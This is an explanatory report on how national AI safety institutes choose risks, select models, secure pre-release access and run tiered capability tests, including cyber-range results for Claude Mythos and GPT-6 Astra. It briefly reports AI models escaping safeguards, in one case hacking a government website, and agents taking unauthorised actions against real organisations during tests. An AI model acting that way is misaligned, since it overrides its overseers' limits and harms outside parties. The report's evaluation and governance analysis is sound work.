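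Bias had become less prominent in the institute's list of risks before ministers removed it. The February 2024 testing scope included effects on individuals and society but did not name bias, even though the institute published the career experiment in the same document and promised to build on it.

The May 2025 agenda has six domains. Cyber misuse covers hacking, and dual-use science covers research skills that could also help someone make a weapon. Criminal misuse includes other crimes, such as fraud. Under autonomous systems, staff study whether AI could escape human control. Human influence covers manipulation and emotional dependence on chatbots. Although the institute dropped one group of social harms, it added others under societal resilience, a new domain in 2025 that includes overreliance on AI, job losses and markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact.

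Career advice remained a research topic, but in a different form. As part of its work on human influence, the AI Security Institute planned to study whether people who ask a model about their health, relationships or career end up better or worse off. That question is useful, but an average result could hide the earlier finding. The average would look good if the advice helped most users a little, even if it steered poorer teenagers away from well-paid jobs.

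### Two governments rename their institutes

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

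In the same announcement, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to evaluate. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had also promised that it would explore social harms such as bias and misinformation.

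Two critics objected in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. The founding paper had promised to build on the work of organisations including his. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

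Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He said his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which promotes safe and responsible adoption. He defended the security focus by citing a clear rise over eighteen months in the models' abilities most relevant to national security. He also warned that the models themselves might become a danger, so loss of control stayed in the remit.

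Kyle's letter was only a partial answer to Birtwistle. He showed that someone in government was working on bias, but he did not name an organisation that would test each new frontier model for it. A programme that helps developers build fairer systems does not test whether the next popular chatbot gives rich and poor teenagers different advice.

The US AI safety institute's remit began to change before the institute was renamed. Smith (2025), citing a report in Wired, says the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave new instructions to scientists who worked with its AI safety institute. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged them to look for discrimination in models' outputs. Smith called the change short-sighted.

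Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would be industry's main government contact for testing. The department told it to evaluate American models, to assess rival countries' systems and check them for backdoors, and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

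The department also told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The British criteria are based on what a risk *could* do, so they include dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated. Loss of control was one of these in June 2025, and the American task list does not mention it. By October 2026 The Straits Times was reporting that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. An institute that waits for a risk to become demonstrable may start work on it only after an incident like this one. Under the British approach, however, the institute needs some other way to exclude remote possibilities, because almost anything could happen.

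*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) argued that the government had put speed and competitiveness ahead of accountability. It said that a security focus is easier to measure but may be too narrow. The three writers had analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI Action Plan. About 94% of civil society groups and individuals, whom they classed together, emphasised the public interest, responsible AI or safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer rules. The commenters chose to take part and were responding to the whole plan, so their comments are weak evidence of what the public wanted from one institute.

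Carvão and colleagues also noted that OpenAI had suggested in March 2025 that the government turn the institute into a single "front door" for companies. The institute's new role as industry's main contact resembles that proposal, but the resemblance does not prove that OpenAI's request caused the change.

Others saw continuity. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson was right that model evaluation and the search for security weaknesses would continue. But the critics were mostly concerned about subjects outside that core, such as fairness, which Lutnick's statement did not assign to any other agency.

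Some work on bias continued elsewhere in NIST. In May 2026 the agency removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a separate group of outside organisations, and gave it a new emphasis on innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). Despite the new name, one of the consortium's task groups deals with "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", according to ANSI (2026), the American standards organisation.

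### Institutes with other priorities

Several other governments kept fairness in their institutes' remit or chose different tasks to suit their own circumstances. India announced its institute in January 2025 and asked it to support research that uses Indian data and suits the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. The government's related research projects include work on reducing bias and auditing algorithms. A model that developers have tested mainly in English can work badly for Tamil or Bengali speakers without British or American testers noticing.

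Singapore's digital regulator ran an exercise in late 2024 in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models, because most existing tests reflected Western societies. Japan's institute included fairness and privacy in its September 2024 evaluation guide, which followed the principles in the government's AI guidelines for business.

In early 2025, France brought together four existing state bodies in a national institute, without creating a new legal entity. The institute's tasks include supporting AI regulation, which makes sense because French authorities have to apply the European Union's AI Act.

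A wider remit spreads staff more thinly, and a small institute that covers everything may find little that is new. But these choices show that the results of applying the British criteria depend on the country. A harm may be widespread in one population but not in another, and whether government is best placed to deal with it depends on the country's other institutions.

### Revising the list

The British institute revises its priorities partly by using threat models, which describe who might cause a harm and by what steps. For cyberattacks, its staff work out dangerous scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security partners. They then define the abilities an AI model would need in each scenario and estimate how skilled the attacker would have to be. For other crimes, they work with the Home Office and the police, and ask how much an AI model adds to what a criminal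 can already find on the internet or the dark web, because risks deserve more attention when the model adds more.

The institute borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to study loss of control. In fault tree analysis, for instance, engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. This helps when there are few past incidents to learn from.

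Threat models add detail to risks that someone has already identified. To find new ones, the institute looks for early signs of danger, known as horizon scanning, and takes advice from across government, the security agencies and wider society. Its societal resilience team also planned to collect evidence on how people and businesses use AI, partly to identify new risks. The mix of advisers matters because security agencies mostly report on threats they already follow, such as hostile states, and have little reason to look at, for example, the career advice that chatbots give teenagers.

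Child sexual abuse material is an example of how a subject is added to the list. Ministers assigned it to the AI Security Institute's new criminal misuse team in February 2025, and the research agenda described it as an emerging area that May. The institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes a protocol for companies that build or host AI models, which the institute published in December with Thorn, a child safety organisation. The institute also helped to shape a change in the law. Because it is illegal to create such images for any purpose, developers could not test directly whether their models would produce them. The new measures, introduced in November 2025, would let the government authorise selected organisations to run these tests under strict conditions.

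Child abuse material meets some of the criteria better than others. The harm is severe, and only the state can make the necessary tests legal, so the argument for government involvement is stronger than it is for cyberattacks. The link with the most advanced models is weaker. Image and video tools have improved quickly, but the institute is particularly worried about open-weight models, which need not be at the frontier. If it had strictly required a link to advanced capabilities, it might have excluded child abuse material for much the same reason as bias. The two are treated differently because people judge the severity of the harms differently.

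The institute also studies how far people, helped by other AI systems, can monitor what an AI system is doing. In October 2026, after frontier models had hacked organisations during tests, ministers gave the institute the more practical task of working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital ministry on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents.

### Harm without an owner

A bad choice of risks becomes apparent when harm occurs in an area that nobody was assigned to study. An outsider can check for this by taking a known harm and finding out which body, if any, was responsible for testing for it beforehand, and whether that body had the staff and legal powers to do so. The dates of the first evidence of harm, the assignment and the first useful result show how long the gap lasted.

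AI-generated abuse videos come close to such a case. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* records 13 of them in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, though these counts depend partly on how hard the charity looks. Police were already responsible for the crime, but nobody had the legal power to test directly whether a new model could be used to commit it. The institute was assigned the subject early in 2025, and the protocol appeared near the end of that year. Earlier work might not have prevented the rise, since offenders can alter models after release, but it would have given companies guidance before the material became common.

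An institute can also study a danger for years that isn't real. This mistake is harder to notice than missing a real danger, because if no harm occurs, the warnings may have prevented it. An institute's threat models should therefore include observations that would lower a risk's priority, such as repeated studies in which people with a model do no better than people with a search engine.

Responsibility can also become unclear when a government creates a second body. In its October 2026 budget plans, Britain promised an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Someone still has to test the specialised biological design tools that anyone can download. The institute may already do this as part of its work on dual-use science, but it keeps the details of that work secret,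 so the public cannot tell whether anyone is responsible for the testing.

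## Choosing models and getting access before release

Once an institute has decided which risks to test for, it has to choose which models to test. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute said that it could not evaluate every released model, so it estimated how likely each one was to have harmful abilities. It looked at the computing power ("compute") used to train the model and at how accessible the model was likely to be. The institute called these measures proxies and hoped to develop more rigorous ones. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results.

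The two measures can give opposite rankings. A developer may restrict its strongest model to a few approved partners, while anyone can download an open-weight model that is only months behind the frontier in cyber skills. It is not obvious which model an institute should test first, and the published criteria contain no rule for deciding.

### Compute as an early signal

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It helps institutes choose models mainly because developers plan it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. An institute that hears of an unusually large training run can reserve staff and ask for access months ahead. Officials can also compare rival models on one scale without access to any of them. Among general models trained at about the same time and by similar methods, more compute usually means more ability.

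Training compute becomes a weaker signal of a model's abilities as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to train language models also halved every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues reported for image recognition, then after two and a half years a developer could use 10^24 operations to train a model with the same abilities and dangers as one that originally took 10^25. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, as the Stanford researchers did with LLaMA, to gain some of the stronger model's skill without repeating its training.

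A training figure also leaves out the computing that people pay for when they use a model. In Zero Energy, the UK institute's simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute noted that a bigger budget could improve the results. Two attackers with the same model may therefore have quite different capabilities, depending on how long each can afford to run it.

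Small specialised models are the hardest to catch with a threshold on training compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only a hundred-thousandth of 10^25 operations to train. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a vast number of harmless models, so an institute has to identify dangerous biological tools by what they do.

Besides missing some models that should be tested, a fixed threshold includes others that needn't be. As chips get cheaper, more developers each year can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, and many of these models will be well behind the frontier. An institute that tested everything above the threshold would spend a growing share of its time on models with no new capabilities.

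### Europe's legal threshold and America's secret one

The European Union put a compute threshold into law. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so notice can arrive while the model is still in training. A developer that considers its model an exception has to make the case. In Britain, the institute itself has to identify the model and then ask for access.

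The lawmakers expected the number to become outdated, so they let the Commission change it when algorithms or hardware improve. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' ministers then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. This is much quicker than passing a new law, though developers may release several new models in the meantime.

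The Act can also cover models below the threshold. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that such a model is as capable as those above the threshold, or that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then designate the model as posing a systemic risk, taking into account its test results, number of users and other criteria. This helps with efficiently trained models, but only if the experts notice them, which is easier after release. These rules apply only to general-purpose models, so they would not cover a small program for designing proteins, which Britain's institute is free to test.

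The United States bases its threshold on ability. Under a presidential order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, uses classified tests of hacking skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". For hacking, this avoids the errors of a compute threshold. However, the government needs information about a model, and probably the model itself, before anyone can tell whether the government ought to see it. A model that was very good at biology but unremarkable at hacking would not qualify.

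The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, but they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

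Compute is most useful for deciding whom to contact and when, because it is the only one of these measures available before there is a model to test. A short test can then show how much further work on the model is worthwhile.

### What developers hand over

In May 2026 the US institute, CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models.

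It is hard to tell from these numbers how much the government is testing, because several evaluations may concern the same model and the agreements also cover work after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Without a list of the models and dates, outsiders cannot work out what share of the five companies' releases CAISI saw in advance.

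The agreements give testers access they could not get by buying a subscription, including time with the model before release and a version with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI said developers "frequently" supply such versions, so presumably they do not always.

The third is the option to test in classified settings. A government specialist cannot send a question about nuclear weapon design to a developer's computers over the internet, because the question itself may be secret. Testers need to run the model, or connect to it securely, at a site that meets the government's rules for secret material. Specialists from several agencies can then take part, and they report back through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

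The developer still decides when a model is ready to share, which version the testers get and how long they have it. If it keeps training the model during testing, the public may receive a version with abilities the testers never saw. The developer also has reasons to be cautious about sharing. The Congressional Research Service points out that storing sensitive details about models in government systems creates a target for hackers, and that companies may face more probing questions about their training data and their own tests.

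OpenAI has promised some private evaluators more than this. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and can talk to the staff responsible. Checkpoints let a tester see when a worrying behaviour first appeared, which is very difficult to work out from the finished model.

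OpenAI chose the four evaluators and was under political pressure after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agreements show that a developer can give evaluators access quickly when it has a reason to. They are weaker evidence of what it would do for a tester it had not chosen, or when under less pressure.

### An order with an unpublished framework

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It instructs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". These partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the models to strengthen their defences before attackers had anything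 similar.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public does. Many summaries are slightly wrong in describing it as 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework's terms. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, says an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the original order could make American companies less competitive.

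The order explicitly rules out its use to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" and stresses how much administrative machinery it sets up. It also describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before deployment, but CAISI had signed its agreements the month before. The order creates a second channel for testing, with the main roles given to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, while CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is only consulted. A developer may therefore have to deal with two sets of government testers, although Howard Lutnick had promised industry a single main contact.

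A White House official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the framework by its August deadline, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the framework covered tests of hacking ability and that the government was inviting companies to take part voluntarily. More than a month later, the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

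Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to do badly on them. That reason does not apply to the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens to the results. A small company cannot prepare for rules it has not seen. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Leaving them out also matters for safety, because a review before release is most valuable when the developer cannot take the model back.

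The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the framework could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. While the framework remains secret, outsiders can check only the first of these, and only if a company discloses that it declined.

### Autumn 2026

The UK institute's access came into doubt within weeks of the framework's completion. Some of the account is on the record, but much of it comes from newspapers' unnamed sources.

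Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September 2026, without giving the UK institute access beforehand. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and trade committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also confirmed that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so in early September the problem did not affect every American developer.

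Anthropic's reasons are less certain. The Financial Times quoted unnamed British officials who saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The officials may be right, but a developer worried about a dangerous model might also have limited the number of testers.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had examined them. Its sources, also unnamed, said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official defended the practice to Politico, saying that these were American companies and that the government had done the same with every new frontier model. By defending the request, the official more or less confirmed it, which makes this report stronger than one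 based only on complaints. Still, the official was anonymous, and neither company had replied to ITPro when it published its own article.

The reported request was about who goes first, but under the American order, going second could mean getting no access before release. If American agencies used their full 30 days and the developer then released the model immediately, the British testers would have no time with it beforehand. They could avoid this only if the developer delayed the release or the American government counted them among its trusted partners. The order does not mention foreign governments.

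Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 two days before the report, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day. If the request covered those models, the public learned of it only after the chance to test them before release had passed.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri later wrote that the institute's access "was restored after 17 days". That is exactly the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the figure may reflect when journalists heard the news more than how long the institute went without models.

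Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was the first named minister to speak about the restored testing, and he was more careful. In October, he confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express noted that the government did not list all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Argon is made by Google, while the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan's example therefore shows that the institute was testing a new American model, but not that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing theirs. He was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

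In December the institute published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested without their safeguards. It almost certainly needed OpenAI's help to do this, but the results do not show that it received GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The institute said it planned to run the test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post.

The British government was still relying on persuasion at the end of November, when Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records.

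The autumn's events show a weakness in the British arrangement even if every anonymous source was wrong, because Anthropic was free to leave the institute out and did so. If the sources were right, another government can also interrupt the institute's work with a request to two companies.

### Asking or compelling

In 2024 the House of Commons science committee worried about reports that the institute could not get some models before release, despite the companies' promises at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly. The committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, according to Wired-Gov. Naming developers requires no power over foreign companies, and it gives developers some reason to cooperate even when nobody can force them to.

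By November 2026 another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wanted legislation. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers of access among ten gaps in British safeguards, noting that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model nor any action when the institute and the company disagree about its safety. The committee proposed a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* says that under this plan the institute would supply the technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

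Keeping the two bodies apart would protect companies' willingness to cooperate under the voluntary system. A company's engineers are more likely to explain a model's odd behaviour to researchers who want to understand it than to an inspector who can fine the company. Companies under a legal duty may also provide only what the law specifies, and it is difficult to write a statute that requires as much help as OpenAI has promised its four evaluators, including access to checkpoints and staff.

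The more serious difficulty for Britain, which the committee acknowledged, is that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then sell there later or not at all. If the American government had asked the same developer to withhold the model from British testers, the developer could satisfy both governments only by staying out of the British market.

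Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Smith presents this as a drawback of regulation, but compulsory testing cannot explain the British figure because Britain had no frontier AI law at the time. The EU's extra four percentage points are a rough guide to how many more releases its stricter rules might delay or prevent, although they include the effects of privacy and competition law as well as the AI Act.

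Smith was writing against an amendment the government tabled to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. She reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which people lose oversight or control of an AI agent. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* also presents the amendment as a way to learn how such incidents happen, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow.

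Neither version would reliably give the institute access to a new model before release. A power that applies only after an incident comes too late. Under Smith's broader reading, the law covers a developer because an energy company or data centre uses its model, which also normally happens after release. The bill might help with the next model from a developer that already had such customers, but the government would have to write that into the later rules.

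The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and to fine a developer that refuses. But the Act does not require developers to wait for the Commission to test a model before they release it.

American policy is harder to classify because the framework is voluntary, yet the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company that has seen this may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review. The government therefore gets much of the benefit of compulsion without published rules that set out what a company must do or give a court a basis for deciding whether the government has gone too far.

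In September the White House also persuaded six companies to sign an accord on audits and outside evaluations, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors may see more of a company than an institute does, but the company hires them, and they lack the government's secret information.

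The strongest case is for requiring developers only to tell the institute about a forthcoming frontier model and give it access for a fixed minimum period before release. Anything beyond that could remain voluntary. The United States could impose this duty on the companies that matter most. Britain could try, but it would need American consent or a market that developers were unwilling to lose. Until it has one of these, its best way to keep access is probably to offer tests useful enough that companies want them.

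### Models that arrive late or not at all

Access has clearly failed when a developer releases a frontier model that no institute has tested. Outsiders can spot this only if institutes or developers disclose what they tested. The public knows about Mythos 5.1 largely because the institute's director confirmed it in a letter to a committee chair. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show whether it missed any important releases.

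A test that was too short is harder to detect, because "tested before release" can describe two days of work or two months. The difference matters because some tests take a long time. GPT-6 Astra's median Zero Energy run lasted 42.6 hours. Testers usually repeat a run, since a model may succeed once by luck, and ten such runs in succession would take almost 18 days for one test of one kind of risk. Testers could finish sooner by running several at once, if the developer allowed them enough computing capacity.

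An institute could reveal such failures by publishing a few facts about each model: when it received the model, whether the safeguards were off, how many days it had working access, when the model was released, and whether the developer changed the model in between. None of this would help an attacker. If the number of days shrank from one release to the next, or developers more often supplied versions with safeguards intact, outsiders could see that access was getting worse before any developer refused it outright.

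An institute that doesn't get access to a model before release can usually start testing it on release day, as any customer can. By then, it has to test with the safeguards in place, and attackers have access to the model too. With a model like Mythos 5.1, which only approved partners could use, the institute can't test it even then.

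## Testing a new model quickly

Testers with early access to a model may have only a few weeks to examine it, and the most informative tests can take longer. Institutes therefore run quick tests on every model they examine and save the slow ones for models that do surprisingly well. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (a post from October 2024) describes three tiers of testing. The light tier is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. If a model beats the previous best in a dangerous area, the institute moves to the standard tier, which adds manual work and takes one to two weeks. If there is a large jump in ability or a worrying result, the institute then moves to the elevated tier, in which experts work on the model for several weeks.

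The institute called this scheme a work in progress. A model that went through all three tiers one after another would need at least five weeks of testing, if "several weeks" means three or more. The American framework gives the government at most 30 days. For the models that most need thorough testing, an institute therefore has to run the tiers at the same time or finish testing after release.

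### From question sets to studies with people

Testing starts with automated tests, in which software gives the model a long list of questions and grades its answers. The questions test whether the model can give instructions in a field such as chemistry, solve practical problems and coach a user. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but open answers reveal more. The UK institute uses another language model to grade the open answers against experts' marking guides, and compares a sample of its grades with those of human experts. Testers can cover many subjects this way in a few days. But real users do not work through prepared questions, and the institute advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. A clear improvement on earlier models in a dangerous subject justifies further work, though the institute's post gives no figure for how large the improvement has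 to be.

To find out whether a model can carry out a plan, which questions cannot show, testers connect it to tools, such as a command line, and give it a task with many steps. A common format in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", in which the model has to break into a target system and find a hidden piece of text. Software can check the answer, so these tests also fit into the light tier. The 70 short tasks that AISI used to compare open and closed models are of this kind. Eighteen of them suit a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight normally require more than ten years in the field. Skill at one kind of task is a poor predictor of skill at the others, so testers need a mixture. If a model succeeds at the hardest tasks, testers have good reason to check whether it can combine these skills in a complete attack.

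Specialists then test the model themselves, which evaluators call expert red teaming. The UK institute does this in two ways. In scenario-based probing, an expert asks for help with each step of a defined activity, such as a particular crime. In goal-based probing, the expert starts with a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explores how far the model can get. The standard tier has room for a small amount of this work, and a full exercise belongs to the elevated tier. Experts can follow up answers that no question writer expected, but they usually try each scenario only once, so a striking result may be luck. If the model repeatedly supplies a step that criminals normally fail at, the institute has reason to measure how much the model would help ordinary people.

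For hacking, testers can also use a cyber range, which is a simulated company network such as Zero Energy. The 2024 scheme does not mention ranges, so it gives no duration for them. Attempts need little human work but can take a long time. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy lasted almost two days. A completed attack shows what the model can do by itself, but not whether it would get past defenders or whether an unskilled person could direct it.

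Human uplift studies address the second of these questions. Researchers give one group the model and another group existing tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well they do. This is the most direct way to measure how much a model helps, but also the slowest. Researchers need many participants, and tasks that are harmless but still resemble the dangerous activity. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 45%, for example, they would need about 160 people in each group.

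An institute does not have to repeat such a study for every model. UK AISI uses the results to learn what level of ability is worrying, and can then watch for that level with automated tests. This saves a lot of time, but the scores may become a less reliable guide to how much a model helps people as models and their users change. A score that meant little help for beginners one year could mean more help the next if new models give clearer explanations.

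The main weakness of testing in tiers is that a model that does badly in the quick tests never reaches the slow ones. The institute listed this as an open scientific problem because it did not know how well one tier's results predict the next's. One inexpensive check would be to occasionally run the slower tests on a model with unremarkable quick-test results. If experts obtained dangerous help from the model that the question sets had missed, the institute would know that it was stopping too early.

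### Preparing before the model arrives

Testers do most of the work for a fast evaluation before they have the model. The UK institute designs its experiments, drafts the report and has senior researchers review both in advance. The draft includes the methods, the comparisons and the general form of the conclusions. Once the testers have access, they use one set of tasks to adjust prompts and tools to suit the model. They then measure the model on a different set, because using the same tasks would lead them to overestimate its ability.

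The institute fixes its testing plan before seeing the data, which it calls preregistration, a term from medicine and psychology. This saves time and makes it harder to report only the most striking results. The institute also periodically tests publicly available models so that it has figures to compare a new model with on the first day.

Shared software saves more time. The UK institute built Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and released it for free in April 2024. Inspect sends prompts to a model, gives it tools, keeps track of long exchanges and grades the results. A researcher can write a test once and run it on many models. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* (2026) reports that the institute added dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024 and a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes (closed computing environments) in August 2025. Another of the institute's tools, optstop,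 ends a test early once the estimate is precise or stable enough. The US institute also uses Inspect, which makes it easier for the two to reproduce each other's work, but an error in the software could affect both.

Testing quickly is only worthwhile if the sandbox is secure. In 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its evaluations, and said in October that work remained.

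These preparations let a fairly small organisation test many models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or more than one a month.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK institute published its test results within a week, since Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* covered them on 14 April. The institute had tested the model before deployment but did not say in its post when it received access, so the testing may have taken longer than a week.

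UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how testers first measured separate skills, giving the model five attempts at each capture-the-flag task. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

They also gave it ten attempts at The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving as it approached that limit. It was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of the ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

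Mythos Preview's performance was uneven across attempts. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, not far above the older model. Most of the improvement came from the attempts in which Mythos Preview got past the point where it usually stopped. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) points out that the later stages take longer and demand more specialist knowledge, so an average of 22 steps doesn't mean that the model did about two-thirds of the work.

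In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

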